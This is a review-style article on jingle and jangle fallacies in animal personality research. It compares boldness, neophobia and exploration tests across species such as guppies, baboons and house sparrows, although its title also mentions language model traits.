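# Jingle and jangle fallacies in naming animal tests of boldness, neophobia and exploration, and in naming language model traits

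## What are jingle and jangle fallacies, and how are boldness, neophobia and exploration tested?

Researchers commit the jingle fallacy when they assume that two measures capture the same thing because they share a name, and the jangle fallacy when they assume that two measures capture different things because their names differ. Psychologists described both fallacies in the early twentieth century, mostly with school tests in mind. Biologists who study animal behavior have since found them in their own field.

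Suppose one laboratory lowers a strange object into a tank and calls a fish bold if it swims up and touches the object. A second laboratory puts a fish in a shelter, opens the door, and calls the fish bold if it comes out quickly. *Animal personality* (Carter, Feeney and colleagues, 2012), a review of how biologists measure traits like boldness, lists published examples of both uses, including Frost and colleagues (2007) for the reaction to a new object and Brown and Braithwaite (2004) for emergence from shelter. The fish that touches the object may not be the one that leaves the shelter first. If it isn't, the two laboratories have studied two properties under one word, and anyone who pools their results to learn whether bold fish live longer will get an answer about neither property.

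### The two fallacies and their history

Wikipedia's *Jingle-jangle fallacies* credits the jingle fallacy to the psychologist Edward Thorndike, in a 1904 textbook on mental and social measurement, and the jangle fallacy to Truman Lee Kelley, in *Interpretation of Educational Measurements* (1927). *Beyond redundancy*, an article on the growing number of constructs in psychology, also places the jingle fallacy first. The Wikipedia article paraphrases Thorndike rather than quoting him, so it is better evidence that he made the argument than that he coined the word.

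Thorndike objected to treating unequal things as equal. *The Rasch Model derived from E.L. Thorndike's (1904) Criteria* (Linacre, 2000) reprints his criticism of a spelling test that Joseph Rice had given to 18,000 children. Rice gave equal credit for each of 50 words. Thorndike found that in a group of about 120 children, 30 misspelled "certainly" and only one misspelled "because", so a point for the first word was not equal to a point for the second. His rule was to "call equal only those things which can be interchanged" without affecting the result. Thorndike was writing about units of measurement, but the rule also applies to names. By this standard, two boldness tests deserve the same name if a researcher could swap one for the other and reach the same conclusions.

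Kelley gave an example of the opposite fallacy. Educators treated "achievement" and "intelligence" as separate things, although the evidence suggested that they overlapped a great deal.

Wulff and Mata (2025), in *Escaping the Jingle-Jangle Jungle*, give current examples from personality questionnaires. For the jingle fallacy, they point to two scales both named "orderliness". One contains the statement "I do unexpected things" and the other "I can never find anything". A spontaneous person with a tidy desk would agree with the first statement but not the second. For the jangle fallacy, they use "grit" and "conscientiousness", which psychologists have both used as names for items such as "I finish whatever I begin".

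Definitions of the fallacies vary slightly. Wulff and Mata describe the jangle fallacy as the use of different labels for the same measure. Wikipedia's broader definition covers two measures with different names that capture the same construct. Carter and colleagues place the error in the label itself, whereas older definitions place it in the assumption that people draw from the label. Under the older definitions, a shared name is harmless until someone relies on it, so a count of shared names proves little by itself. *Psychological measures aren't toothbrushes* reports that a database of the American Psychological Association holds 19 different tests called "theory of planned behavior questionnaire" and 15 called "job satisfaction scale". Some of those 15 may well agree with one another, so to show a jingle fallacy, someone has to give two of them to the same people and compare the results.

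*The jingle fallacy in comprehension tests for reading* reports that two standard tests with subtests named "reading comprehension" correlated at only 0.21 in one sample of readers and 0.15 in another. On this scale, 0 means no linear relation and 1 means that one score predicts the other perfectly. Squaring the correlations shows that the tests shared about 4 percent of their variation in the first sample and 2 percent in the second. The readers were average to very skilled, and a narrow range of ability tends to lower correlations. Even so, a teacher working with such readers would pick out different people as the good ones depending on which test they used.

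The personality psychologist Jack Block brought the terms "jingle fallacy" and "jangle fallacy" into the debate over human personality in 1995. *Science fallacies in the Jingle Jangle Jungle* (Gardiner, 2020) quotes his complaint that the jingle fallacy "suggests agreements that do not exist" and that the jangle fallacy produces needless duplicates, sometimes because researchers do not know the history of their subject. Block thought both fallacies waste scientific time and keep knowledge from accumulating.

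The problem reached animal research through comparisons between species. Gosling (2001), in *From mice to men*, reviewed studies of animal personality and found that some dimensions appeared in several species, but that the lack of standard descriptors made them harder to summarize. Réale, Reader and colleagues (2007), in *Integrating animal temperament within ecology and evolution*, cited Gosling's observation that researchers measure one trait by different methods and use one method to measure different traits. Carter and colleagues then applied the jingle and jangle vocabulary to the tests themselves. They also noticed that fixing one fallacy can cause the other. If "exploration" of a new object and "exploration" of a new arena appear to be different things, the natural solution is to give each test its own trait name. But if the tests were measuring one trait after all, that trait now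 has two names, which is a jangle fallacy.

### Personality, constructs and validity

Behavioral ecologists, who study how behavior helps animals survive and reproduce in their environment, long treated most behavioral differences between members of a species as noise around the best strategy. Research on animal personality tries to explain some of those differences. For example, an individual may keep taking risks even when caution would serve it better. Boldness can get an animal more food but also expose it to more predators, which raises the question of why natural selection has not settled on a single level of boldness.

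Réale and colleagues use both "temperament" and "personality" to mean differences between individuals that are consistent over time, across situations, or both. The animals themselves can change, as long as the differences between them remain consistent. For example, all the fish in a tank may grow calmer with age, provided that the calmest in spring are still among the calmest in autumn. The definition excludes passing states, such as hunger, and oddities peculiar to one animal, such as their example of a cat that prefers corn.

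Repeatability puts a number on consistency. A researcher tests each animal at least twice and divides the variation in scores into two parts: the variance among the animals' lasting averages, $V_A$, and the variance from one trial to the next within the same animal, $V_W$. Repeatability is then

$R = V_A / (V_A + V_W)$.

If $V_A$ is 4 and $V_W$ is 6, repeatability is 0.4, which means that lasting differences between individuals account for 40 percent of the variation. When repeatability is 0, an animal's score doesn't help predict how it will differ from others next week, and when it is 1, each animal gets exactly the same score every time. Behavioral ecologists count a behavior as a personality trait only if it is repeatable.

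A test score, even a repeatable one, records only behavior, such as how many seconds a fish waits in its shelter. Nobody can observe boldness itself, and psychologists call an unobserved property of this kind a construct. The word that a researcher attaches to the score, such as "bold", is a trait label. Readers from different fields can understand the same sentence about boldness differently, because behavioral ecologists usually use "trait" to mean a measured and repeatable piece of behavior, while psychologists use it to mean the construct behind the behavior.

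Carter and colleagues use an analogy from the psychometrician Jum Nunnally to distinguish repeatability from validity. The researcher is an archer, the test is the bow and arrow, and the trait is the target. Reliability, which in animal research usually means repeatability, is how tightly the arrows cluster. Validity is how close they land to the center. An archer with a bent sight can put every arrow into the same spot a foot to the left. Similarly, a fish might take about 40 seconds to leave its shelter every week for a year because it is a slow swimmer. Its score would be highly repeatable but wouldn't be a valid measure of boldness.

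Unlike the archer, a researcher cannot see the target, and so has to judge validity indirectly, from how scores on several tests relate to one another. Convergent validity is evidence that tests meant to measure the same construct agree, and discriminant validity is evidence that tests meant to measure different constructs do not agree too closely. If two tests both measure exploration, the same animals should score high on both, and neither score should closely match scores on a test of aggression.

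Many tests start out with weaker support than this. A test has face validity when it looks as though it measures the trait in question, and Carter and colleagues note that researchers often assume face validity without confirming it. For example, Hall used defecation in an open arena as a sign of emotionality in 1934, because animals under emotional stress tend to defecate. According to Carter and colleagues, Denenberg (1973) validated the measure, which had by then been in use for almost forty years, by comparing defecation with physiological responses to the same test.

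### Five tests and the numbers they produce

In a test of animal personality, the experimenter sets up a situation and measures the animal's response. Researchers also study personality by asking people who know the animals to rate them, or by recording what the animals do when undisturbed. The test outlines below are typical, but details differ between laboratories and species.

In a novel-object test, the experimenter places an object that the animal has never encountered, such as a colored plastic toy, in a place the animal already knows. The usual score is the latency, the number of seconds until the animal touches the object or comes within a set distance of it. Some researchers also record the closest approach or the total time spent near the object. Others place the object beside food and subtract the time the same animal takes to reach food without the object, so that they don't mistake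 hunger for boldness. Researchers commonly treat a long latency as a sign of neophobia, the avoidance of new objects, places or foods.

In an open-field test, the experimenter puts the animal in a bare, unfamiliar arena for a fixed number of minutes and records how far it moves, how many grid lines it crosses or how much of the floor it visits. With rodents, observers may also count how often the animal sniffs or rears up on its hind legs. The test can be forced, with the animal placed in the arena with no way out, or free, with the arena connected to a refuge or the home cage so that the animal can choose whether to enter. Carter and colleagues conclude from earlier work that free tests are more likely to measure voluntary exploration, and forced tests fear or anxiety. A mouse that travels far in a forced test may be inspecting the arena or trying to escape from it, and the experimenter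 can't tell which from the distance alone.

The emergence test measures how long an animal takes to leave a shelter. In one version, the experimenter puts the animal in a box, lets it settle, opens the door onto an unfamiliar area and times its exit. In another, the experimenter startles the animal in its home so that it hides, then times how long it takes to come out again or resume what it was doing. Both versions yield a latency in seconds, but only the first involves a new place. The first version is hard to tell apart from the start of a free open-field test, since the time to leave the box is the time to enter the field. When two tests overlap this much, some of the agreement between their scores may be what psychologists call method variance, meaning agreement that comes from the shared procedure.

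In a predator test, the experimenter presents a model of a predator, or a live one behind a barrier. The score may be the distance at which the animal flees, the time until it feeds again, or how much it moves while the threat is present. A control trial without the predator is essential, because otherwise a response to a change in surroundings could be reported as boldness toward predators. Dingemanse and colleagues (2007), whose work Carter and colleagues describe, watched sticklebacks explore while a predator sat in the next compartment, and again while that compartment was empty. They found no significant difference. The fish were apparently responding to a change in their surroundings and not to the predator, and the researchers relabeled the behavior "exploration-avoidance of an altered environment".

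In a novel-food test, the experimenter offers a food the animal has not eaten before, or a familiar food in an unfamiliar color. The score is the time until the first bite, the amount eaten or the time spent handling the food. Carter and colleagues use such a test to question their own earlier work on baboons, in which they cut off the data after a certain time. They ask whether all the baboons that handled a new food for more than 150 seconds were equally bold.

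That doubt extends to every test with a time limit. If half the fish are still in the shelter when a ten-minute trial ends, those fish all score 600 seconds, which hides any differences among them. A very frightening stimulus has a similar effect. If a model hawk sends every bird into cover for the whole trial, the test cannot distinguish one bird from another. A protocol also doesn't always measure the same trait in a new species. Open ground is dangerous for many animals, but it may be safer for a species whose predators hunt mainly in dense cover, and then crossing it quickly would not indicate boldness.

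### Two definitions of boldness

Some of the disagreement over tests comes from a disagreement over the word. Carter and colleagues attribute the wider definition to Coleman and Wilson (1998) and to Toms, Echevarria and Jouandot (2010). For these writers boldness is the propensity to take risks, especially in novel situations. Réale and colleagues proposed a narrower one, in which boldness is the reaction to "any risky situation, but not new situations". Novelty, on their proposal, belongs to a separate category. Their full scheme has five:

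- shyness-boldness, the reaction to a situation that is risky but not new, such as the presence of a predator or a human;
- exploration-avoidance, the reaction to a new situation, including a new habitat, a new food or a novel object;
- activity, the animal's general level of activity, best measured somewhere neither risky nor new;
- aggressiveness, hostile behavior toward members of the same species;
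- sociability, the reaction to the presence or absence of members of the same species, leaving aggression aside.

Réale and colleagues give neophobia no category of its own because they count it as part of exploration and expect natural selection to act mainly on exploration. They leave neophobia to researchers who study the mechanisms behind exploration. Their choice assumes that avoiding new things and seeking them out belong on a single scale. That is debatable, because an animal could be slow to approach anything strange and still investigate it thoroughly once it got there.

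Applied to the five tests, the two definitions give different labels to the same behavior:

| Test | Risk-taking, novelty included | Réale and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Novel object | boldness | exploration |
| Open field, unfamiliar arena | boldness | exploration |
| Emergence into an unfamiliar area | boldness | exploration |
| Emergence at home after a scare | boldness | boldness |
| Predator | boldness | boldness |
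| Novel food | boldness | exploration |

So by the narrower definition, the laboratory that lowered a strange object into the tank was measuring exploration. The other laboratory may have been measuring boldness, depending on where its shelter opened.

The narrower definition is practical because it names a trait after the situation in which researchers measure it, so they don't have to guess whether the animal feels fear. Réale and colleagues thought that terms such as "anxiety" and "emotionality", which do require that guess, had put ecologists off the subject. But risk and novelty are hard to separate in practice. Réale and colleagues concede that a new object can also be a risky one, since for all the animal knows it may be a predator. A plastic pike is meant as a threat, but it is also a new object to a fish raised in a laboratory. Réale and colleagues still follow the old usage in their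 own review when they summarize work on great tits, writing of "boldness towards novel objects", which by their own scheme should be exploration.

Réale and colleagues offered the scheme as a working tool that others could refine once there was enough evidence from many species. Carter and colleagues report that researchers have adopted it widely, though Toms and colleagues were still using the wider definition three years after the scheme appeared. The five terms name categories of traits, and Réale and colleagues do not assume that the traits within a category are correlated. For example, a bird's reactions to a model hawk and to an approaching human both fall under shyness-boldness, but researchers have to measure both to find out whether the birds that are bold toward the hawk are also bold toward the human.

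## Do different tests of boldness rank the same animals alike?

Few researchers have given the same animals several boldness tests and compared the scores. In their review, Carter and colleagues could name only one study designed to check boldness tests against one another, plus two related papers, one of them their own. White, Meekan and colleagues (2013) also noted that such comparisons were rare in *A Comparison of Measures of Boldness and Their Relationships to Survival*. The existing comparisons cover about a dozen species, and their results conflict. In some species, an animal that is bold in one test is usually bold in the next, while in others its score on one test doesn't help predict its score on another.

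### Guppies in three tests

Carter and colleagues had in mind a study of guppies. In *The validity of three tests of temperament in guppies (Poecilia reticulata)*, Burns (2008) gave individual fish an open-field test, an emergence test and a novel-object test. For the emergence test, Burns covered one end of a tank to make a refuge, lifted a sliding door and timed how long the fish's head took to appear outside. For the novel-object test, Burns recorded how soon each fish came within 4 centimeters of the object and what share of the trial it spent that close.

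Toms, Echevarria and Jouandot (2010), in *A Methodological Review of Personality-Related Studies in Fish*, report that the open-field and emergence tests were moderately reliable, with correlations above 0.25. Scores on these two tests correlated with each other but not with scores on the novel-object test. An experimenter who chose the boldest guppies by their reaction to a novel object would probably have chosen different fish from one who watched them leave a shelter.

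Guppies' scores on the novel-object test varied too much from trial to trial to agree closely with any other measure, so a poor match with another test doesn't show that guppies have two kinds of boldness. Burns suggested that some fish came near the object only because they were swimming around a lot. In many trials the fish never approached it, and Burns thought that 300 seconds might have been too short.

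The agreement between the other two tests, open-field and emergence, is also weak evidence that both measure boldness. Burns judged the open-field test to be a good measure of boldness and exploration but rejected the emergence protocol along with the novel-object one. Several guppies shot out of the refuge as soon as they could, which looks more like fear than boldness, and guppies may not regard the covered end of a tank as safe. Both tests also give high scores to a fish that swims readily through unfamiliar open water, and an earlier experiment on guppies suggests that this is why they agree. Budaev (1997), in *Personality in the guppy*, used a larger set of tests and, according to Toms and colleagues' summary, found two separate dimensions, one of activity and exploration and one of fear and avoidance. The time a fish took to emerge was related to activity and exploration but not to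 fear, so a guppy that comes out quickly may be an active explorer but no less fearful than the others.

### Sunfish facing a stick and a new food

Coleman and Wilson (1998), in *Shyness and boldness in pumpkinseed sunfish*, found clearer disagreement between two tests in a natural population of young fish. In one test, they extended a red-tipped meterstick toward each fish. They scored the fish as bold if it let the stick come within 5 centimeters and shy if it retreated at once. In the other, they offered a new food, invertebrates in a net among water plants. They scored a fish as bold if it came within 5 centimeters of the food and shy if it never approached.

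Individual fish behaved consistently toward both the stick and the food, but their scores on the two tests did not correlate. Inconsistent behavior within a test is therefore a less likely explanation for the lack of correlation here than it was for Burns's novel object. Coleman and Wilson concluded that boldness is context-specific. They reasoned that natural selection may favor one level of risk-taking in defense against predators and another in exploring the surroundings, so there is no reason to expect a fish to take the same level of risk in both.

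Toms and colleagues also suggest that at least one of the two tests may not have measured boldness. For instance, hungry fish take more risks, so a shy fish that loses out in competition for food may be quick to try a new source. Either explanation could account for the missing correlation. In their review, Carter and colleagues observe that researchers tend to choose between the two according to what they set out to study: those looking for links between traits say that the behavior depends on context, while those validating a test say that the tests measure different traits. The choice makes little difference to someone pooling published results, because under either explanation a sunfish's reaction to a stick doesn't predict its reaction to food.

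Coleman and Wilson also watched the fish's normal behavior before and after introducing largemouth bass, which prey on them. The fish with intermediate reactions to the meterstick were the boldest foragers and the boldest toward the bass. If boldness were a single scale, the fish that tolerated the stick best should have been the boldest in both situations. An ordinary correlation can miss a pattern that peaks in the middle, because it measures only how well a straight line fits.

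Setting also mattered in an earlier sunfish study. Wilson and colleagues (1993), whose work Toms and colleagues describe, put unfamiliar wire traps in the water and classed the fish that swam in as bold and those that stayed outside as shy. In the wild, the two groups differed in how close they stayed to other fish, what they had eaten and how they reacted to people, but these differences disappeared in the laboratory.

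### Baboons facing a snake and a new food

Carter, Marshall and colleagues (2012), in *How not to measure boldness*, made a similar comparison with 57 wild chacma baboons of both sexes and a range of ages, from two troops in Namibia. Over three years, the researchers placed a stuffed puff adder, a venomous snake, beside the baboons' paths. They noted whether each animal approached, called out, bared its teeth, raised its tail, stopped or backed away. On other occasions they left out an unfamiliar food, such as a boiled egg dyed red or green, a piece of dried apple or a slice of orange. They timed how long each baboon took to approach the food and how long it spent inspecting and handling it.

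The baboons' reactions to the snake did not correlate with their reactions to the food. Both were only modestly repeatable from year to year (0.26 for the food and 0.34 for the snake). Scores this unstable can hide a real correlation, but most of the baboons met each stimulus more than once, so chance variation is less likely to have hidden a strong one.

In the snake test, the most alarmed baboons inspected the snake longest. Carter and colleagues had expected the calmest to do so, because a bold baboon should show little alarm at a snake and be willing to stay and look at it. They concluded that the test did not measure boldness and renamed the response "anxiety". On this reading, an anxious baboon reacts strongly to a threat and then keeps its attention on it.

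The result supports the claim that the two tests measured different things. It gives much less support to the new name, because a missing correlation doesn't show which test should be called a test of boldness. Carter and colleagues used "boldness" for the response to the food. Réale and colleagues define boldness more narrowly, as the reaction to risk and not to novelty. Under that definition, the snake response should have been called boldness and the food response exploration.

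The long inspections also have more than one possible explanation. Fish researchers often treat an animal that approaches a predator as bold. A baboon that stands and stares at a snake could be anxious, curious, or keeping track of a danger. An independent measure of anxiety, such as stress hormone levels, would help to decide between these explanations.

### What the baboon scores predicted

A later experiment partly tested both labels. In *Personality predicts the propensity for social learning in a wild primate*, Carter and colleagues (2014) let baboons meet a new food alone, gave some of them the chance to watch an experienced baboon handle it, and then offered it to them alone again. The researchers predicted that anxious baboons would watch the demonstrator for longer, because they had paid attention to the snake for longer. Instead, the calmer baboons watched longer. In a second task,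 where the food was hidden in a milk carton, anxiety made no difference to whether a baboon watched.

The failed prediction is only weak evidence against the idea that the snake test identifies generally watchful animals, partly because a snake and a companion with food are very different things to watch. The published figures are also hard to reconcile. The estimated effect of anxiety on watching time is −2.79 with a standard error of 0.51, which implies a test statistic of about −5.5 and would indicate a strong effect, but the paper gives −2.01, which would indicate a borderline one.

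Anxiety did predict how the baboons behaved after watching a demonstration with the new food. The more anxious animals then handled the food for 2.7 times as long as before, while calmer animals handled it for 1.4 times as long, an increase that was not statistically significant. Bolder baboons also improved more than shy ones. Both scores therefore predicted social learning, so the snake score must reflect something that matters beyond encounters with snakes. That is a good reason to keep it separate from the food score, whatever it is called. However, the researchers retested only 16 baboons after a demonstration.

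The study's design partly builds in the link between boldness and learning, because each baboon's first encounter with the new food was also its boldness test. The hidden-food task, in which a baboon had to tip up or tear open an opaque carton to find dried maize kernels, is a more independent check. Bolder baboons were more likely to get the food out, while anxiety had no detectable effect. This suggests that the boldness test measures willingness to handle unfamiliar things, not just appetite for dyed eggs.

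### Do observers agree with the tests?

Ratings by people who knew the baboons well also agreed to some extent with the food test. Carter, Marshall and colleagues (2011), in *Evaluating animal personalities*, asked seven observers to rate the boldness of 58 baboons on a five-point scale, from animals that retreat readily to those that behave in an assured, unrestrained way. The observers had followed the troops for at least three months, had not watched the food tests and did not discuss their ratings. Their ratings were consistent with one another, and the typical rating for each baboon correlated with its food-test score at 0.56, so the two shared about 31 percent of their variation.

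This is the best evidence that the food test deserves the name "boldness", since the ratings were based on months of ordinary behavior and not on a second test with a similar procedure. The researchers used principal component analysis, which condenses related measurements into a few summary scores, to reduce the test's five measurements to two scores. The ratings matched the score that mainly reflected how long a baboon inspected and handled the food, but had no significant relationship with the one that mainly reflected how quickly it approached. Speed of approach is the usual score in a novel-object test, so a researcher who had recorded only that would have concluded that the observers and the test disagreed.

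Carter and colleagues also collected comparisons of ratings with tests in captive animals:

| Species | Animals | Significant correlations between ratings and tests |
|---|---|---|
| Black rhinoceros | 53 | 0.25 to 0.62, in 12 of 48 comparisons |
| Cheetah | 44 | 0.26 to 0.39, in 22 of 75 comparisons |
| Great apes, four species | 20 | 0.56 |
| Fallow deer | 15 | 0.79 |
| Chacma baboon (wild) | 58 | 0.56 |

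The rhinoceros and cheetah studies compared many rated qualities with many responses, so nobody would expect every pair to match. But reading only the sizes of the correlations in the table gives too favorable an impression, because about three quarters of the comparisons in those two species were not significant, and the highest correlation comes from the smallest sample.

### Damselfish in a new tank and at home

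Many researchers give each animal a single emergence test and treat the result as a measure of its boldness. Beckmann and Biro (2013), in *On the Validity of a Single (Boldness) Assay in Personality Research*, examined this practice in two species of coral reef damselfish. They measured once how long each fish took to leave a holding container for an unfamiliar environment. They then repeatedly recorded how active the same fish was in its home tank and how long it took to come out of shelter after a disturbance.

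The fish behaved very consistently at home, but the emergence test did not predict how they behaved there. Beckmann and Biro found that its results did not correlate with the first, second or third home observation, or with each fish's average after adjusting for how quickly it got used to the procedure.

One weakness is that they ran the emergence test only once. A fish that was unsettled that day would get a misleading score, and *Individual consistency in the behaviors of newly-settled reef fish* warns that single tests probably make correlations between behaviors look weaker than they are. Repeating the home observations can't correct an unreliable emergence score. But most published work that relies on a single emergence test has the same weakness, so the result is still a fair warning about how researchers use the test, even if repeating it might give more reliable scores.

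Familiarity also complicates the comparison. Edwards and colleagues (2013) had criticized earlier work by Biro on one of the two species because the fish got used to their surroundings during testing, so an apparent measure of activity also measured exploration. The later study adjusted for habituation, which dealt with part of this problem, but a new tank was still less familiar than a home tank, and this may well explain why the two tests did not correlate. The missing correlation is expected under the narrower definition, which counts only emergence at home as boldness, but it is a problem for researchers who hold the wider definition and use the two tests interchangeably.

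### Species in which boldness tests agree

Agreement is clearest in another small fish, the two-spotted goby. *Context Consistency and Seasonal Variation in Boldness of Male Two-Spotted Gobies* reports strong correlations among four measures: an emergence test, an open-field test, the time it took to catch the fish, and how long the fish stayed still after a disturbance. Catching a fish has little in common with waiting for it to leave a shelter, so a shared procedure is less likely to explain these correlations than it was for the guppies. In rainbow trout, Wilson and Stevens (2005) estimated boldness in five situations and found evidence of a behavioral syndrome, meaning a correlation across individuals between behaviors from different traits or contexts. Toms and colleagues also describe Huntingford's (1976) work on sticklebacks, whose responses to a predator correlated with their responses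 in an open-field test.

Stanley, Mettke-Hofmann and Preziosi (2017), in *Personality in the cockroach Diploptera punctata*, reported every correlation between an emergence test and a startle test. In the emergence test, they put a cockroach in an opaque tube, opened the ends and timed how long it took to come out into an arena. In the startle test, they suddenly took the lid off a dark dish and timed how long the cockroach took to move in the bright light. Every measure from one test correlated significantly with every measure from the other, at 0.29 to 0.43 among 63 adults and 0.52 to 0.68 among 24 nymphs (young insects).

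The nymphs' startle scores also correlated with their exploration scores, at between about 0.40 and 0.67, so the startle test agreed nearly as well with a test of a supposedly different trait as with the other boldness test. Perhaps some nymphs were quicker to move than others in any situation. In the adults, the correlations between boldness and exploration were mostly close to zero, and none was significant after correction for the number of comparisons. The adults' boldness tests shared only 9 to 18 percent of their variation, but what they shared was more specific to boldness.

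*Multi-assay approach shows species-associated personality patterns in two socially distinct gerbil species* reports higher correlations. The researchers ran a dark-to-light emergence test in three settings and timed how long gerbils took to put out their heads, and then their bodies. In *Meriones meridianus*, all six correlations between settings were significant, ranging from 0.53 to 0.82. In *Meriones unguiculatus*, the six ranged from 0.34 to 0.91, and only three were significant. Because the researchers took the same measurements each time, this is closer to repeating one test under new conditions than to comparing different tests. In one species, the agreement came mostly from changes within the same animal over time rather than from lasting differences between animals, which are what personality refers to.

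Results for two other species fall in between. *Evaluation of boldness assays and associated behavioral measures in a social parrot* (2016) describes three boldness tests on 33 captive monk parakeets. The seven measures formed three components rather than one, and the component closest to boldness combined measures from the emergence and predator tests. In zebrafish, Moretz and colleagues (2007) compared three possible signs of boldness: approaching a predator, leaving the shoal and resuming feeding after a disturbance. Of the nine correlations that Toms and colleagues report for three strains, only two were significant, at 0.31 and −0.42. A negative correlation would be expected if bold fish approach a predator more often and wait less time before feeding.

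### How common is agreement?

*Novelty at second glance*, a meta-analysis of the reliability of novel-object tests, found strong repeatability overall, though it was higher in short-term studies than in long-term ones. The problem with Burns's novel-object test is therefore not typical of the method. But the meta-analysis only measured how consistent results are when the same kind of test is repeated. There seems to be no comparable estimate of how well different boldness tests agree, so the evidence has to come from individual studies.

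The studies described here compared boldness tests in 13 species. The tests agreed in five (the gobies, trout, sticklebacks, cockroaches and one of the gerbils) and gave mixed results in four (the guppies, zebrafish, parakeets and the other gerbil). In the remaining four (the sunfish, baboons and both damselfish), the main comparison showed no correlation. This is only a rough count, since nobody chose these species to represent animals in general, and "agreed" can mean a correlation as low as 0.29. Still, it shows that researchers can't assume boldness tests are always interchangeable, or that they never are.

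The kind of test seems to matter as well as the species. Emergence scores correlated with open-field scores in guppies and gobies, and with reactions to a sudden disturbance in cockroaches. But the two studies that compared reactions to a threat with reactions to a new food, one on sunfish and one on baboons, found no correlation. This makes it especially hard to justify pooling studies that define boldness by an animal's reaction to danger with studies that define it by willingness to try strange food.

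## Do reactions to new objects, new places and new foods go together?

The sunfish and baboon studies compared a reaction to danger with a reaction to a new food. New foods, objects and places at least have novelty in common, and researchers often assume that an animal that avoids one will avoid the others. Dusang, Henry and colleagues (2025), in *Spatial neophobia is still not correlated with object neophobia*, point out that biologists usually treat a bird's response to a strange object as a measure of its neophobia in general, not of its "object neophobia". If this assumption is wrong, a finding about neophobic birds may hold for only one kind of novelty.

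### Fear of novelty and interest in it

There is a reasonable case for a single sensitivity to novelty. An animal may die if it approaches something dangerous. If it avoids something harmless, it loses only an opportunity, which is why, according to Szabo in *Animal Cognition*, animals generally err on the side of caution. If some individuals are more cautious than others, they might be more cautious about anything unfamiliar.

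New foods, objects and places pose different dangers. A food may be poisonous, an object may be a predator, and a place may have nowhere to hide. A sparrow that feeds in gardens might benefit from ignoring strange objects, which it meets every day, while staying wary of strange seeds.

A second difficulty is that novelty can attract as well as frighten. Réale and colleagues count neophobia as part of exploration, and *Personality predicts collective behavior in greylag geese* describes this as the usual view. Vernouillet and Kelly (2020), in *Individual exploratory responses are not repeatable across time or context*, describe avoidance and approach as two independent responses that the same stimulus can trigger. Greenberg proposed something similar in 1983, after studying warblers and sparrows. In his neophobia threshold hypothesis, as described in *Relationships between juvenile object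 exploration and ecological specialisation in songbirds*, a bird's attraction to a possible food source competes with its fear of the source's novelty.

Suppose a bird's readiness to approach equals its attraction minus its fear. A bird with an attraction of 8 and a fear of 6 would approach as readily as one with an attraction of 3 and a fear of 1. Both would get the same score on a test that times their approach, although the first bird is six times as frightened.

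Researchers use food to try to separate fear of a new object from interest in it. If a strange object is placed beside a hungry bird's usual dish, the bird has a reason to approach, so any extra delay should reflect fear. Without food, the only reason to approach is interest in the object, so the test measures neophilia, or attraction to novelty. The method isn't perfect, because some birds are hungrier than others. Greggor, Thornton and Clayton (2015), in *Neophobia is not only avoidance*, complain that psychologists and behavioral ecologists have used so many protocols, with such conflicting results, that it is unclear what neophobia tests measure.

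When an animal moves around a lot in a new place, it may be restless rather than curious. In *Locomotor activity and exploration*, Leyland, Robbins and Iversen found that new and complex stimuli made rats explore more but not move around more, while amphetamine made them move around more and explore less. The two behaviors were only weakly correlated.

### House sparrows in a new cage

In *Exploration of a novel environment is not correlated with object neophobia*, Kimball and Lattin (2023) let 23 wild-caught house sparrows enter an adjacent cage where familiar objects stood in new positions. They also timed how long each bird took to approach and feed from its dish when a new object was in, on or near it. Neither the time a bird took to enter the new cage nor the time it spent there correlated with its response to the new objects.

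The new cage contained no food, though, so a sparrow's only reason to enter it was interest. Kimball and Lattin may therefore have compared an attraction to new places with a fear of new objects. Dusang and colleagues, in the same laboratory, put food in the new cage and repeated the comparison.

They tested 13 female and 13 male sparrows, each housed in the middle cage of a row of three. After a night without food, each bird had an hour in which it could pass through a gap of about 5 centimeters into one of the side cages, where its food had been placed. Each bird did this twice, once on each side, and had two control trials in which the food stayed in the middle cage. In a separate week, each bird had three trials with a new object at its food dish, such as a jingle bell, a purple plastic egg or a pipe cleaner, and two control trials without one. The sparrows took significantly longer to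 feed in a new cage or beside a new object than in the control trials.

The researchers took six measurements in the new cage and two with the objects. None of the 12 correlations between the two tests was significant. The largest, 0.33, was between the time to feed in the new cage and the time to feed beside a new object. Measurements within each test correlated much more strongly. For example, the time to approach an object and the time to feed beside it correlated at 0.95.

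The birds were fairly consistent in both tests, with a repeatability for time to feed of 0.67 in the new cage and 0.62 with the objects, so unstable scores are not an obvious explanation for the lack of a clear link between the tests. All six correlations between a latency in one test and a latency in the other were positive, from 0.17 to 0.33, as one would expect if wary birds were slightly slow in both. The six are not independent, since they come from the same birds, but they fit a weak link at least as well as no link. Dusang and colleagues acknowledge that they may have had too few birds to detect a weak link.

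The two tests also differed in degree of novelty. *Spontaneous object recognition*, a review of how researchers use novel objects to study memory, describes the psychologist Daniel Berlyne's distinction between absolute novelty, which involves some quality an animal has never met, and relative novelty, in which familiar items appear in an unfamiliar arrangement. Dusang and colleagues gave the side cages the same kinds of perches as the home cage, in different places, so that they wouldn't test reactions to new objects twice. They therefore compared reactions to a rearranged place with reactions to entirely new objects. The correlation could have been lowered by the difference between places and objects or by the difference in degree of novelty.

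Dusang and colleagues themselves raised more serious doubts about the cage test. Some sparrows went straight to the food, as a hungry bird that had overcome its fear would. Others entered at once but never ate, so they could have been exploring or looking for a way out. A forced open-field test has the same ambiguity. Dusang and colleagues concluded that the cage test is probably not suitable for measuring neophobia in house sparrows. If so, the lack of correlation between the two scores is a good reason not to treat them as interchangeable, but weak evidence that fear of new places and fear of new objects are separate traits.

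### Redstarts and finches

In Daurian redstarts, a songbird that cuckoos parasitize in northeast China, reactions to a new place and a new object did go together. Zhang, Santema and colleagues (2021), in *Host personality predicts cuckoo egg rejection in Daurian redstarts*, released each bird into an unfamiliar cage with six perches and counted its hops and flights for two minutes. They also tapped the nest to make an incubating female leave, put a yellow ping-pong ball on or just above it, and timed her return. Among 43 females, those that moved more in the cage tended to return sooner. The correlation was −0.54, negative because a high movement count and a short return time both suggest boldness.

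Testing a caged bird that can't leave has little in common with timing a wild bird's return to her eggs, so a shared procedure probably doesn't explain why the scores agree. The cage score had a repeatability of only 0.31, compared with 0.78 for the return time, but unreliable scores don't explain the agreement either, because they usually weaken a correlation.

Zhang and colleagues didn't exclude a simpler explanation for the correlation, which is that some females are more active in general. An active female who always hurries back to her eggs would seem to have little fear of new objects, and she would also hop around more in the cage. Control trials without the ball showed that females took longer to return when it was there, but Zhang and colleagues calculated the correlation from the full return time, not from the extra delay that the ball caused. Subtracting each female's control time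 would show how much of the correlation is due to novelty.

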